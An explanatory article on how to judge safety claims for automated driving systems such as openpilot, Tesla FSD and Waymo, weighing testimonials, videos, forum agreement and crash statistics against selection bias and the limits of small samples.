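# Safety claims for automated driving: testimonials, user experience and audited data

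## What does it mean to show that a driving system is safe?

Automated driving systems use sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Many new cars can follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. A few can also turn at junctions and stop for red lights, while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The companies that make these systems often call them safe, or safer than a human driver, and cite customers' praise, mileage totals, videos and crash statistics as evidence. Whether this material supports the claim depends on who was driving at the time and what the company means by "safe".

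### Who is driving

The usual classification of driving automation comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes them in plain terms. At Level 0 the car gives only momentary help, such as a warning or emergency braking. At Level 1 it continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At Levels 0 to 2 the human is fully responsible for the driving and must monitor the road. At Level 3 the system drives, and the human must take over when prompted. At Level 4 it needs no human driver within a limited service area. At Level 5, which no existing vehicle has reached, it would need none anywhere.

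Level 2 systems are driver-assistance systems. They include Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and openpilot, comma.ai software that owners add to cars they already have. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, because they do all the driving while engaged; Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. Every system has operating conditions, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and times in which it is able or allowed to drive. NHTSA tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla now aims to offer customers unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars they add to its small Robotaxi fleet.

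The SAE levels describe how responsibility is divided between the human and the system, and are a poor guide to how well the system drives. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, because the level depends on the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. The engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that an advanced Level 2 car may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. It stays at Level 2 because its manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible.

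When a human supervises, the crash record measures the human and the machine together. In a hypothetical example, one car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its drivers miss one in 1,000 of these mistakes. Another car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, but its drivers, who have grown used to it, miss one in ten. Both cars crash once per million miles. Without the drivers, the first would crash every 1,000 miles and the second every 100,000, a difference that the supervised crash record doesn't show.

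The inattentive drivers in this example are realistic. Koopman argues that people become worse at supervising automation as it improves, and he uses stop signs as an example. If a car stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped correctly 999 times in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth. An inattentive driver can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, and a fatal crash can develop in far less time.

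comma.ai's own documentation page, *Safety*, calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for using openpilot safely. The company limits how hard the software may steer, so that the car needs about 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways, and it monitors the driver for distraction. Both measures protect the human's chance to intervene. An alert driver may well react within 0.9 seconds. A driver who has tuned out will not.

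### Comfort, competence, faults and risk

People who praise a driving system may mean that it is comfortable, copes with ordinary trips, has no known dangerous fault, or seldom crashes. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others.

Comfort means smooth braking, steady steering and low strain on the driver, but a comfortable system can still drive badly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a US recall of a system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A passenger might well have found this smoother than stopping fully, as the law requires. Competence on ordinary trips means getting to work and back without the human having to intervene. Users can judge that for themselves, but they may commute for years without encountering a rare hazard, such as a child running out from behind a bus.

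A dangerous fault is a specific behaviour that can hurt someone in a certain situation. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into the bus. Another robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A fleet with such faults could still crash less often overall than human drivers.

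Engineers use two definitions of safety. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, and in practice carmakers apply this to each hazard separately. The other definition, "positive risk balance", means that a system does less harm in total than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen say that Waymo and its former rival Cruise have mostly promoted positive risk balance, and argue that a system can achieve this and still pose an unreasonable risk. NHTSA acts on defects and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net safety record. UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 draw on both definitions. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), they define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for how much risk is acceptable.

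Koopman and Widen seem right that a good average does not excuse a fault that engineers could fix. But they acknowledge that people make all the same kinds of mistake, so their examples cannot show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. One incident is enough to establish that a fault exists, but measuring how often people get hurt requires counting crashes and miles. Those counts still miss some harm. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, and such interference often involves a stationary car and no crash.

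### Crashes per mile

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Analysts usually measure exposure in miles. A fleet with 50 crashes is safer than a fleet with five if it drove a hundred times as far in the same conditions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that raw counts mix a system's behaviour with the scale of its use. Total mileage on its own is no more informative than a raw crash count.

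The crashes and the miles must also come from the same driving. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. A human was supervising in 25 of them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the researchers excluded these and divided the remaining 64 by about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

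A crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that human ride-hail drivers have one crash per 15,414 miles. The same researchers estimated one crash with a meaningful risk of injury, which they took to be any impact at 5 mph or more, per 85,027 miles. A developer that counted only its own harder impacts and compared them with all human crashes would look more than five times safer without any change in its driving.

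Where a system drives matters almost as much. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, but state rates range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A system that drove only in Rhode Island and had 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles would be well below the national rate but about 70% above the state's. Road type, weather and time of day can mislead in the same way. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of Waymo, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied, so those results are not evidence for the safety of openpilot or FSD (Supervised).

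The human crash rate is the benchmark in such a comparison, and crashes have to be counted the same way on both sides. According to IIHS, around half of all crashes go unreported, whereas until 2025 driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to NHTSA. Comparing the raw counts therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are. For a supervised system, the most useful benchmark is a similar driver in a similar car, on similar roads, with the system switched off.

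### What a spotless record can prove

Most people who use a driver-assistance system have no crash to report, and a short piece of probability tells how much that is worth. Suppose that crashes happen at a steady rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. In *n* miles one should then expect *r* × *n* crashes, and the chance of seeing none at all is

**P(no crashes) = e^(−*rn*)**

where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this the Poisson model. If the expected number of crashes is 1, the chance of seeing none is 37%. If the expected number is 3, the chance falls to 5%.

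If someone drives 10,000 miles with a system that crashes at the human rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.04 and the chance of having none is 96%. If the system crashes ten times as often as people do, the expected number rises to 0.41, but the chance of having none is still 67%. Driving 10,000 miles without a crash is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with a system that matches human drivers as with one that crashes ten times as often.

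The same formula gives the highest crash rate that is plausible after a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 5% gives *rn* = 2.996, or about 3. At any rate above 3/*n*, *n* miles of driving would produce at least one crash more than 95% of the time. The upper 95% limit on the rate after *n* miles with no events is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". (The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.7/*n*.) The rule is familiar in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they had not yet seen a particular complication.

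For the driver with 10,000 crash-free miles, the limit is 300 crashes per million miles, about 74 times the human rate. Lowering the limit to the human rate would take roughly 740,000 miles without a crash. The 95% means that if analysts computed such limits from many fresh samples, about 95% or more of the limits would lie above the true rate. It is not the probability that this system's true crash rate is below its limit.

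Deaths are much rarer, so the distances needed are much longer. At the 2025 rate, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death before the upper limit on its death rate fell to the human level. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the almost identical rate for 2013 and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. They also calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

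All of this assumes that the rate stays constant. A software update can change it, and a limit based on motorway driving does not apply to city streets. For a supervised system, the limit applies to the driver and the software together.

### Who selects the cases

The formula also assumes that somebody counted every mile and every crash. Imagine 1,000 people who each drive 10,000 miles with the system that is ten times worse than a human driver. About 670 of them will have no crash, and can honestly say so. Together, though, the 1,000 will have about 406 crashes in 10 million miles, where average human drivers would have about 41. Someone who reads only the 670 crash-free accounts has no way of knowing this. This error is called selection bias, and it occurs when the cases people see differ systematically from those they don't. Because of it, two questions are worth asking of any evidence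 about a driving system.

| Kind of evidence | Who selects the cases? | Who can check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonials, such as openpilot users' accounts of their trips | Users who choose to write, then the developer if it picks which accounts to publish | Hardly anyone beyond the user |
| Videos | Whoever films, edits and uploads the drive | Any viewer can check the footage; only the uploader knows about the drives left out |
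| Volunteer logs | Drivers who choose to take part and decide what to enter | The organisers, for consistency; seldom anyone for the drives themselves |
| Company statistics | The developer, which defines both the crashes and the miles | The developer's own staff |
| Mandatory reports | The regulator sets the threshold; the company finds and files the cases | The regulator, and the public for whatever it releases |
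| Independent analysis | Outside researchers, from records that others supply | Other researchers, if they can get the same records |
| Audited data | The developer compiles the data; the auditor looks for missing cases | The auditor, who has access to the underlying records |

The lower rows also have weaknesses. The Standing General Order, a federal order, requires companies to report certain crashes but not how far their vehicles drove, so the reports give crash counts but not rates. Tesla publishes collision rates for FSD (Supervised), but it chooses which collisions count and which human benchmark to use. Lin and colleagues see a general tension, because the developer usually has the fullest record of miles and failures but also has an interest in the result.

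IIHS faced the same difficulty as an outside organization. Its researchers had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and Waymo, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its driverless mileage. They relied on the company's mileage figures, whereas an auditor would have checked them against the vehicles' logs.

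## What can users' own experience show?

comma.ai has advertised openpilot as "proven on the road". As proof it offered more than 10,000 users, over 100 million miles driven with its devices (56% of them by the software, under supervision) and a selection of users' posts. A personal research page about the project, *comma.ai openpilot*, gives newer totals of more than 20,000 active devices and 300 million miles. The company's home page in late 2026, *meet comma four*, is named after its latest windscreen device and relies on owners' posts, under the words "don't take our word for it". comma.ai gives no crash count alongside any of this.

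Without a crash count, the mileage shows only that people use openpilot a lot. If the software drove 56% of 300 million miles, it drove about 168 million. At the 2025 national rate, American traffic has about two deaths over that distance. The advertised totals would be the same whether openpilot's users had no deaths, two or ten.

The owners' posts are mostly about comfort and heavy use. One owner says that openpilot makes a 12-hour trip feel like six. Another reports covering 9,000 miles with it, with openpilot doing about 93% of the driving. A third describes sipping coffee and watching the rain. There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, and they are decent evidence that openpilot is pleasant and handles long, ordinary trips, but none of them describes an emergency.

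comma.ai reports on its shop page, *comma four*, that 92% of buyers keep the device after a 30-day money-back trial. This figure does take unhappy customers into account, but the company doesn't say how many buyers it covers or when they bought. The page for the previous model, *comma 3X*, has the same 92%, so the company may have carried the number over. An average driver covers about 1,000 miles in a month, which is enough to find out whether the steering is annoying but far too little to learn about crashes.

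comma.ai's engineering documentation is better evidence than its testimonials, because outsiders can check much of it against the published code. Besides the steering limits and driver monitoring already described, *Safety* sets out a requirement that the driver can always take back control at once by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The company says that it derived its requirements from a hazard analysis, follows strict coding rules for safety-relevant software, and tests every release in simulation, on the hardware and in cars. Anyone who modifies the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them all.

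A company blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, describes a separate circuit board, called the panda, that sits between the driving software and the car. The panda passes on commands only while cruise control is on, blocks them as soon as the driver brakes, and limits what they can make the car do. The neural network that chooses the path plays no part in these checks. If it chooses a bad path, the car should therefore still move slowly enough for an alert driver to correct it.

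The post also argues that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option", but this is true only while somebody is watching. If the software fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the panda has no dangerous command to block. The documentation makes a reasonable case that the system guards against one class of hazard, sudden or unstoppable movements, but leaves the rest to the driver. It lists the kinds of test but gives no results, and comma.ai offers the software with no warranty of fitness for any purpose.

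### One driver and a thousand drivers

The table compares two hypothetical systems. The better one averages one major crash every 5 million miles, and the worse one averages one every million. It applies the Poisson formula to one owner who drives 12,000 miles in a year, and to 1,000 such owners.

| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes, one driver | 0.0024 | 0.012 |
| Chance that one driver has no crash | 99.8% | 98.8% |
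| Expected crashes, 1,000 drivers | 2.4 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one crash among 1,000 drivers | 91% | over 99.99% |
| Chance of six crashes or fewer among 1,000 drivers | 98.8% | 4.6% |

A crash-free year is only 1.01 times as likely with the better system as with the worse one. If an owner initially thought the car was equally likely to have either system, a crash-free year should raise their probability that it has the better one from 50% to 50.2%. The owner would have to drive about 3.7 million miles without a crash, which would take 312 years, before that record was 20 times as likely with the better system.

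A crash by a driver we picked in advance is more informative, because it is about five times as likely with the worse system. But drivers in news stories are there because they crashed, and among 1,000 drivers somebody will probably crash with either system. A single crash story is therefore nearly as weak evidence as a single success story.

Counting all 1,000 drivers solves the problem of small numbers. Six crashes or fewer would be normal for the better system and surprising for the worse one. Collecting 1,000 posts is less reliable because drivers choose whether to write them. Suppose that drivers of the worse system who crash are one-fifth as likely to post about their year as those who don't. Their posts will then show about 2.4 crashes per 1,000 drivers, the same rate the better system would show if everybody posted. Collecting a million posts would not remove this bias, but it would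 make the result look more reliable.

People who crash might keep quiet because they are hurt or dead, in a legal dispute, or embarrassed, since the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for what the car does. People who had a fright in the first week may have sent the device back, and people who distrusted it from the start never bought one. The bias can also run the other way. If angry drivers are five times as likely to post, the better system will look worse.

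Sometimes the developer chooses the users. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tesla gave early access to FSD, then a test version, to owners such as presidents of Tesla clubs and to drivers who scored high on Tesla's own safety measure. Even if these users were honest, they were unusually keen or, by Tesla's measure, unusually careful.

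Experienced users also learn to work around faults, and may then stop thinking of them as faults. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study of 26 professional safety drivers who braked or steered early where they expected trouble, and relied on tips from colleagues. The journalist Jason Cipriani describes similar workarounds in TechRadar's *I replaced Ford BlueCruise with an open-source driver-assistance system*, after driving nearly 1,000 miles with a comma four. His truck at first kept too close to the left of its lane, which he fixed by changing a setting. It still drifts slowly from side to side, and he puts a hand on the wheel to stop it. He reports no regrets about the switch.

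### Agreement on forums

When many owners on a forum agree that a system is safe, their agreement is stronger evidence if each has separate grounds for it. Suppose that each of ten owners has seen something twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If their observations are independent, the combined evidence favours safety by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1, but if what all ten saw was the same article, it favours safety by only 2 to 1.

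*Totally Off Topic*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, is a civil and fairly well-informed argument about whether comma.ai's device is better than Tesla's system. One advocate writes that there is "no chance" of openpilot making a driver lose control, then withdraws the claim when another member points out that nobody who has debugged real software could make it. Forums can correct mistakes, but nobody in this thread says how far openpilot has driven or how often it has crashed, and the statistics members cite concern other systems or driver assistance in general. The advocate's main evidence specific to openpilot is a first place in a Consumer Reports ranking. The Drive's *Consumer Reports ranks this aftermarket driver assistance kit above Tesla Autopilot* covered the same result, and comma.ai cites it on both its home page and its shop page. A buyer who sees the ranking in all four places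 could easily mistake it for four separate pieces of evidence.

Members often have a stake in the answer too. An openpilot owner has paid $799 or more and perhaps spent an hour working under the dashboard, and some owners write code for the project. Cipriani spent days asking questions in a chat group for Ford owners before buying. Most people who answer in such groups kept the device. comma.ai also sends buyers who have problems to its own chat group on Discord. Whoever runs a group can delete posts and remove members, and a reader can't tell whether that has happened.

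The posts may describe different systems. Cipriani runs BluePilot, a version of openpilot that volunteers adapted for Fords. In Cipriani's truck it only steers, and Ford's cruise control handles the speed, so Cipriani's praise is little evidence of how well openpilot brakes in a Toyota. Readers can't turn 50 favourable posts, or 50 complaints, into a rate without knowing the software version, the car and the distance driven. Volunteer logs, in which drivers record their trips and takeovers, supply some of these details but have other problems.

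### What Consumer Reports measured

The ranking is much better evidence than the forum. For *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), Consumer Reports tested 17 carmakers' systems and openpilot, which ran on a Comma Two device in a Toyota Corolla. Its staff bought the cars anonymously and drove them on a test track and repeatedly around a 30-mile loop of public roads. openpilot scored 78 out of 100, Cadillac's Super Cruise 69 and Tesla's Autopilot 57. Toyota's own system scored 40 in the same model of Corolla, which makes for an unusually clean comparison because only the driver assistance differed.

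Of the 36 tests, 20 covered lane keeping and speed control. Seven covered controls and displays, four keeping the driver engaged, three making clear when the system was safe to use, and two what it did if the driver stopped responding. The testers thought openpilot and Super Cruise, which watch the driver with cameras, had the best driver monitoring. They also found that openpilot accelerated and braked harshly when it should have held a constant speed. These results, especially those on monitoring, are relevant to safety, but they don't include a crash rate, which a 30-mile loop is too short to measure.

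The result is also six years old. comma.ai gives the year on its home page, but on its shop page it says only that Consumer Reports "rated us as the top driver assistance system", beside a device two generations newer. Brown's *Consumer Reports Tested Active Driving Assistance Systems. Who Won?* (2020) reports that the organization's ranking for consumers in autumn 2020 put Super Cruise first. openpilot was included in a report for the industry, in which Consumer Reports said that it did not endorse after-market modifications for all consumers. By 2023 the organization was using 40 tests. Autoblog's *Ford BlueCruise tops Consumer Reports tests of advanced driver assist systems* (2023) lists Ford first with a score of 84 and does not list openpilot. openpilot may have improved greatly since 2020, but a score from that year can't show it.

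### How experience builds trust

Even someone who remembers every mile accurately may draw the wrong conclusion about rare dangers. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums. Half the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one for real money.

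One of the six problems resembles the decision to relax behind the wheel. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. In a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the win. Psychologists have argued about whether sampling error accounts for the whole effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts a suggestion by Fox and Hadar that it does, though the paper's subtitle implies that something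 else contributes. The dispute makes little difference for driving. The experiment's percentages don't carry over to the road, because its rare outcomes had chances of 2.5% to 20% and each point was worth two cents. But the sampling problem must be far worse on the road, because hardly any driver will ever experience a major crash.

Drivers seem to relax as uneventful miles add up. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022, most of whom had both the FSD test version and Autopilot, the older system for motorways. With Autopilot on, 46 described taking their eyes off the road, and 15 described daydreaming or nodding off. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. By contrast, 25 found using FSD more work than driving themselves, and 19 found it more stressful. One user took control 43 times on an 11-mile round trip with FSD.

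Drivers watched the less reliable system more closely, as Koopman's argument about supervision would predict. FSD has improved since then, and Cipriani, who used it for several years, calls the later versions "really good". If FSD now feels as dependable as Autopilot did in 2022, its users may have relaxed in the same way, but interviews from 2022 can't show whether they have. The counts also don't show how common inattention was, because the researchers recruited on Tesla forums, 91% of their interviewees were men, and people may leave out habits they would rather not admit.

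Cameras avoid that last problem. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) used cameras to record 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, though in about half of the cases the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to stop the warnings before they escalated. On 16 occasions, drivers ignored the warnings until Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the trip, and one person accounted for 12 of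 these.

A companion study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system for a month. The researchers split the drivers into three groups, all of which were distracted more often when using the system than when driving unaided. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system. IIHS's earlier study of the Volvo system, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month's use.

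These samples are small, and nobody in them was using openpilot. Autopilot at the time measured attention through steering wheel movements, whereas openpilot monitors the driver's face, which may well work better. The Tesla study covered 12,000 miles, about what an ordinary driver covers in a year, which is too little driving to show whether the inattention caused more crashes.

Still, the findings are a reason to be careful with testimonials about trust. Cipriani writes that the comma four is "earning my trust with every drive" and now drives hands-free on longer trips, which openpilot allows if the driver watches the road. But a dangerous system could have earned the same trust, because it too would probably go 1,000 miles without a crash.

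### People who have seen it fail

The same questions apply to testimony against a system. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labelers, who had annotated video from customers' cars to help train FSD. One said, "We have all seen it fail," and seven said they would not trust it to drive them.

They had seen failures because Tesla assigned them clips to label, and clips of mistakes are useful for training. Mukherjee and colleagues note that FSD had covered more than a billion miles by about 2024. If it made one dangerous error per million miles, that distance would supply 1,000 alarming clips, and a labeler who watched them all day would form a terrible opinion of it. A labeler can't work out an error rate from the worst seconds of many millions of miles. Nor can an owner, who sees every mile of the car's driving but only a few thousand miles in total.

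Most labelers may also have missed the most serious cases. Three former employees said that a special team handled near misses with pedestrians and that Tesla restricted access to that team's footage. Reuters did not see the videos and relied on descriptions. The nine were a small part of a department that grew to about 300, and since colleagues may have watched the same clips, their accounts aren't fully independent. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. The article's criticism of Tesla's crash statistics rests on other evidence.

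The labelers can support narrower but still important claims about specific faults. Five of them described teams that worked on FSD's trouble with school buses, and others recalled it failing to make way for emergency vehicles or to brake on motorway exits. These details are much more useful than the seven statements of no confidence, because engineers and regulators can look for the same faults elsewhere.

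Individual stories for or against automated driving can't show whether it saves lives more often than it contributes to deaths. Mukherjee and colleagues tell of Max Paul Franklin, who had a heart attack and let FSD drive the 13 miles to a hospital emergency room, which may have saved his life. They also describe the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla drifted into a damaged motorway barrier in 2018 with the company's older driver-assistance system on. Over-reliance on that system contributed to his death.

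### Complaints as warnings

User reports are most valuable for discovering hazards. One well-documented case can show that a hazard exists, however many other users are satisfied, because most of them will never have encountered the same situation.

Medicine relies on reports in this way. Hertwig and colleagues mention a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about one child in 14,000. Few doctors see a case, so one doctor's experience is a poor guide. Drug regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from many doctors and patients and look for clusters. A cluster is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, because many cases go unreported and some would have happened without the drug.

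Complaints about driving systems can work in much the same way, sometimes informally. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. In one video, light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down, and Tesla assigned people to work on the effects of sunlight. Engineers would be unlikely to find that fault from a crash rate.

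Reports to NHTSA can lead to an official investigation. In October 2025 the agency opened one into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after reports that the system had broken traffic laws. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprinted news-agency dispatch, gives the details. NHTSA had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other owners had complained that FSD misread traffic lights or didn't stop fully at red ones, and that Tesla had neither fixed the problem nor admitted it. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, the stage before any decision on whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk and need a recall. It was still active in May 2026, according to Reuters.

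Fifty-eight reports from 2.88 million cars, or about one per 50,000, were enough for investigators to know what to examine. That rate doesn't mean the fault is rare, because nobody knows how many drivers braked in time and never reported it. The reports also don't show that FSD runs red lights more often than people do.

A user's report is most useful when it includes the car, the software version, the place, the weather, whether the system was on, and what the driver did. Cipriani mentions seeing reports that a recent update made cars steer unexpectedly into another lane. Such reports are of little use without these details, which would let comma.ai or an outsider try to reproduce the fault. A comma four stores about ten hours of footage that owners could use to provide them, and owners can pay to keep the footage for longer.

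Drivers who report a real incident can still be wrong about its cause, so investigation also protects developers from mistaken complaints. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas over claims of sudden acceleration (Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected*, 2026). The agency found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026).

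Another petition shows how little evidence can start the process. In September 2026, somebody asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so it must judge what the three videos can prove about a fleet of roughly 1,000 cars.

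## What can videos and side-by-side comparisons show?

A genuine video of a failure, like a well-documented complaint, proves that the failure can happen, and a clip of a car handling a difficult junction proves that it can do so at least once. Neither clip shows how often the car fails or succeeds, because the publisher chose which attempts to show.

Suppose one system fails on half its attempts at a certain route. A film crew that makes ten attempts has a 99.9% chance of recording at least one without a failure. Another system fails on one attempt in 100, and a critic who films 300 attempts has a 95% chance of recording at least one failure. The resulting videos could easily make the far worse system look flawless and the better one look dangerous. Publishing more clips wouldn't reveal the failure rate, since a critic with 100 clips of failures might have made 100 attempts or a million.

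### Company demonstrations

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through Californian streets. According to its caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all".

In January 2023, Reuters reported sworn testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, about how the company made the video. He testified in the lawsuit over Walter Huang's death. Tesla had picked the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto, and used a 3D map of it. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy answered "It does not" when asked whether the video showed what Autopilot could do in a production car at the time.

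Tesla and Musk did not respond to Reuters, but Elluswamy testified that the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Musk's emails from 2016 partly support this. In one quoted by Carscoops, he said it was "fine to hardcode some of it", meaning that engineers could write instructions for that particular drive, because Tesla would replace them with production software later. He also planned to tell people that the car would be able to do this in future. Filming a prototype is fine if the audience knows that it is one, but according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023), Musk also dictated the opening text, which said that the car was driving itself.

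Tesla's report to California for 2016 gives some idea of how often the cars needed help. It lists 182 disengagements, events in which a human took over or the system handed back control, in 550 miles. Harris found in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that nearly all of them involved four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog says that Tesla drove 96% of the miles on three rainy October days, mainly to shoot footage for advertisements.

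That is about one disengagement every three miles. If disengagements happened at random, about 19% of five-mile drives would have none, or about 21 such drives in 550 miles. The report doesn't give the number of takes, and a cautious driver may take over when nothing is wrong. Still, a crew could fairly easily record a drive without disengagements even if the system needed a human every few miles.

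Careful preparation of the route can also make a system look more capable than it is. In October 2024 Tesla showed about 20 prototypes of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, driving around a film studio's lot near Los Angeles. Two former employees told Reuters that staff had tested the cars there every night from 6 p.m. until dawn for weeks beforehand and had filmed the route. Data labelers then spent hundreds of hours identifying kerbs and road markings in the footage. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about this.

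Waymo also maps streets in detail before it opens in a city, which is a legitimate way to prepare. It offers rides only in the areas it has prepared. Musk, however, has said that Tesla's software can find its way through unfamiliar places, and an event on a rehearsed route is not evidence of that.

Viewers may also be unable to tell how much the human contributed to the driving. In November 2026, Tesla ran an advertisement for its self-driving software featuring a 93-year-old driver. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print requires this driver to watch the road. The people who would benefit most from such a system may be the least able to supervise it, and footage of an uneventful trip can't show whether they could intervene if something went wrong.

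### Users' clips and side-by-side drives

In August 2026 a Tesla driver reported that FSD had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The car was running version 14.3.7, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026). Reuters reported that Tesla had already started a project on railway crossings after earlier news reports of the problem. The new case suggests that the project hadn't fully solved it.

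The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against FSD, tried to calculate an error rate from 21 YouTube videos by customers, which showed just over seven hours of driving. Its *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022) assessed whether FSD was acceptably safe and how quickly it was improving. Because of selection bias, an error rate from this footage describes only the drives that customers chose to upload. The trend is also doubtful, because the videos covered versions released in December 2020 and September 2021, and people's reasons for uploading may have changed in between.

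Users can also come under pressure about what they publish. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) describes how James Locke, founder of a Tesla owners' club, tweeted that a new version of FSD still needed a lot of work. Musk replied that early testers shouldn't ask to join and then complain. Locke apologised, and two days later called the software "amazing". That same month, a Tesla lawyer had cited "experiences shared by our customers" in defence of FSD's safety.

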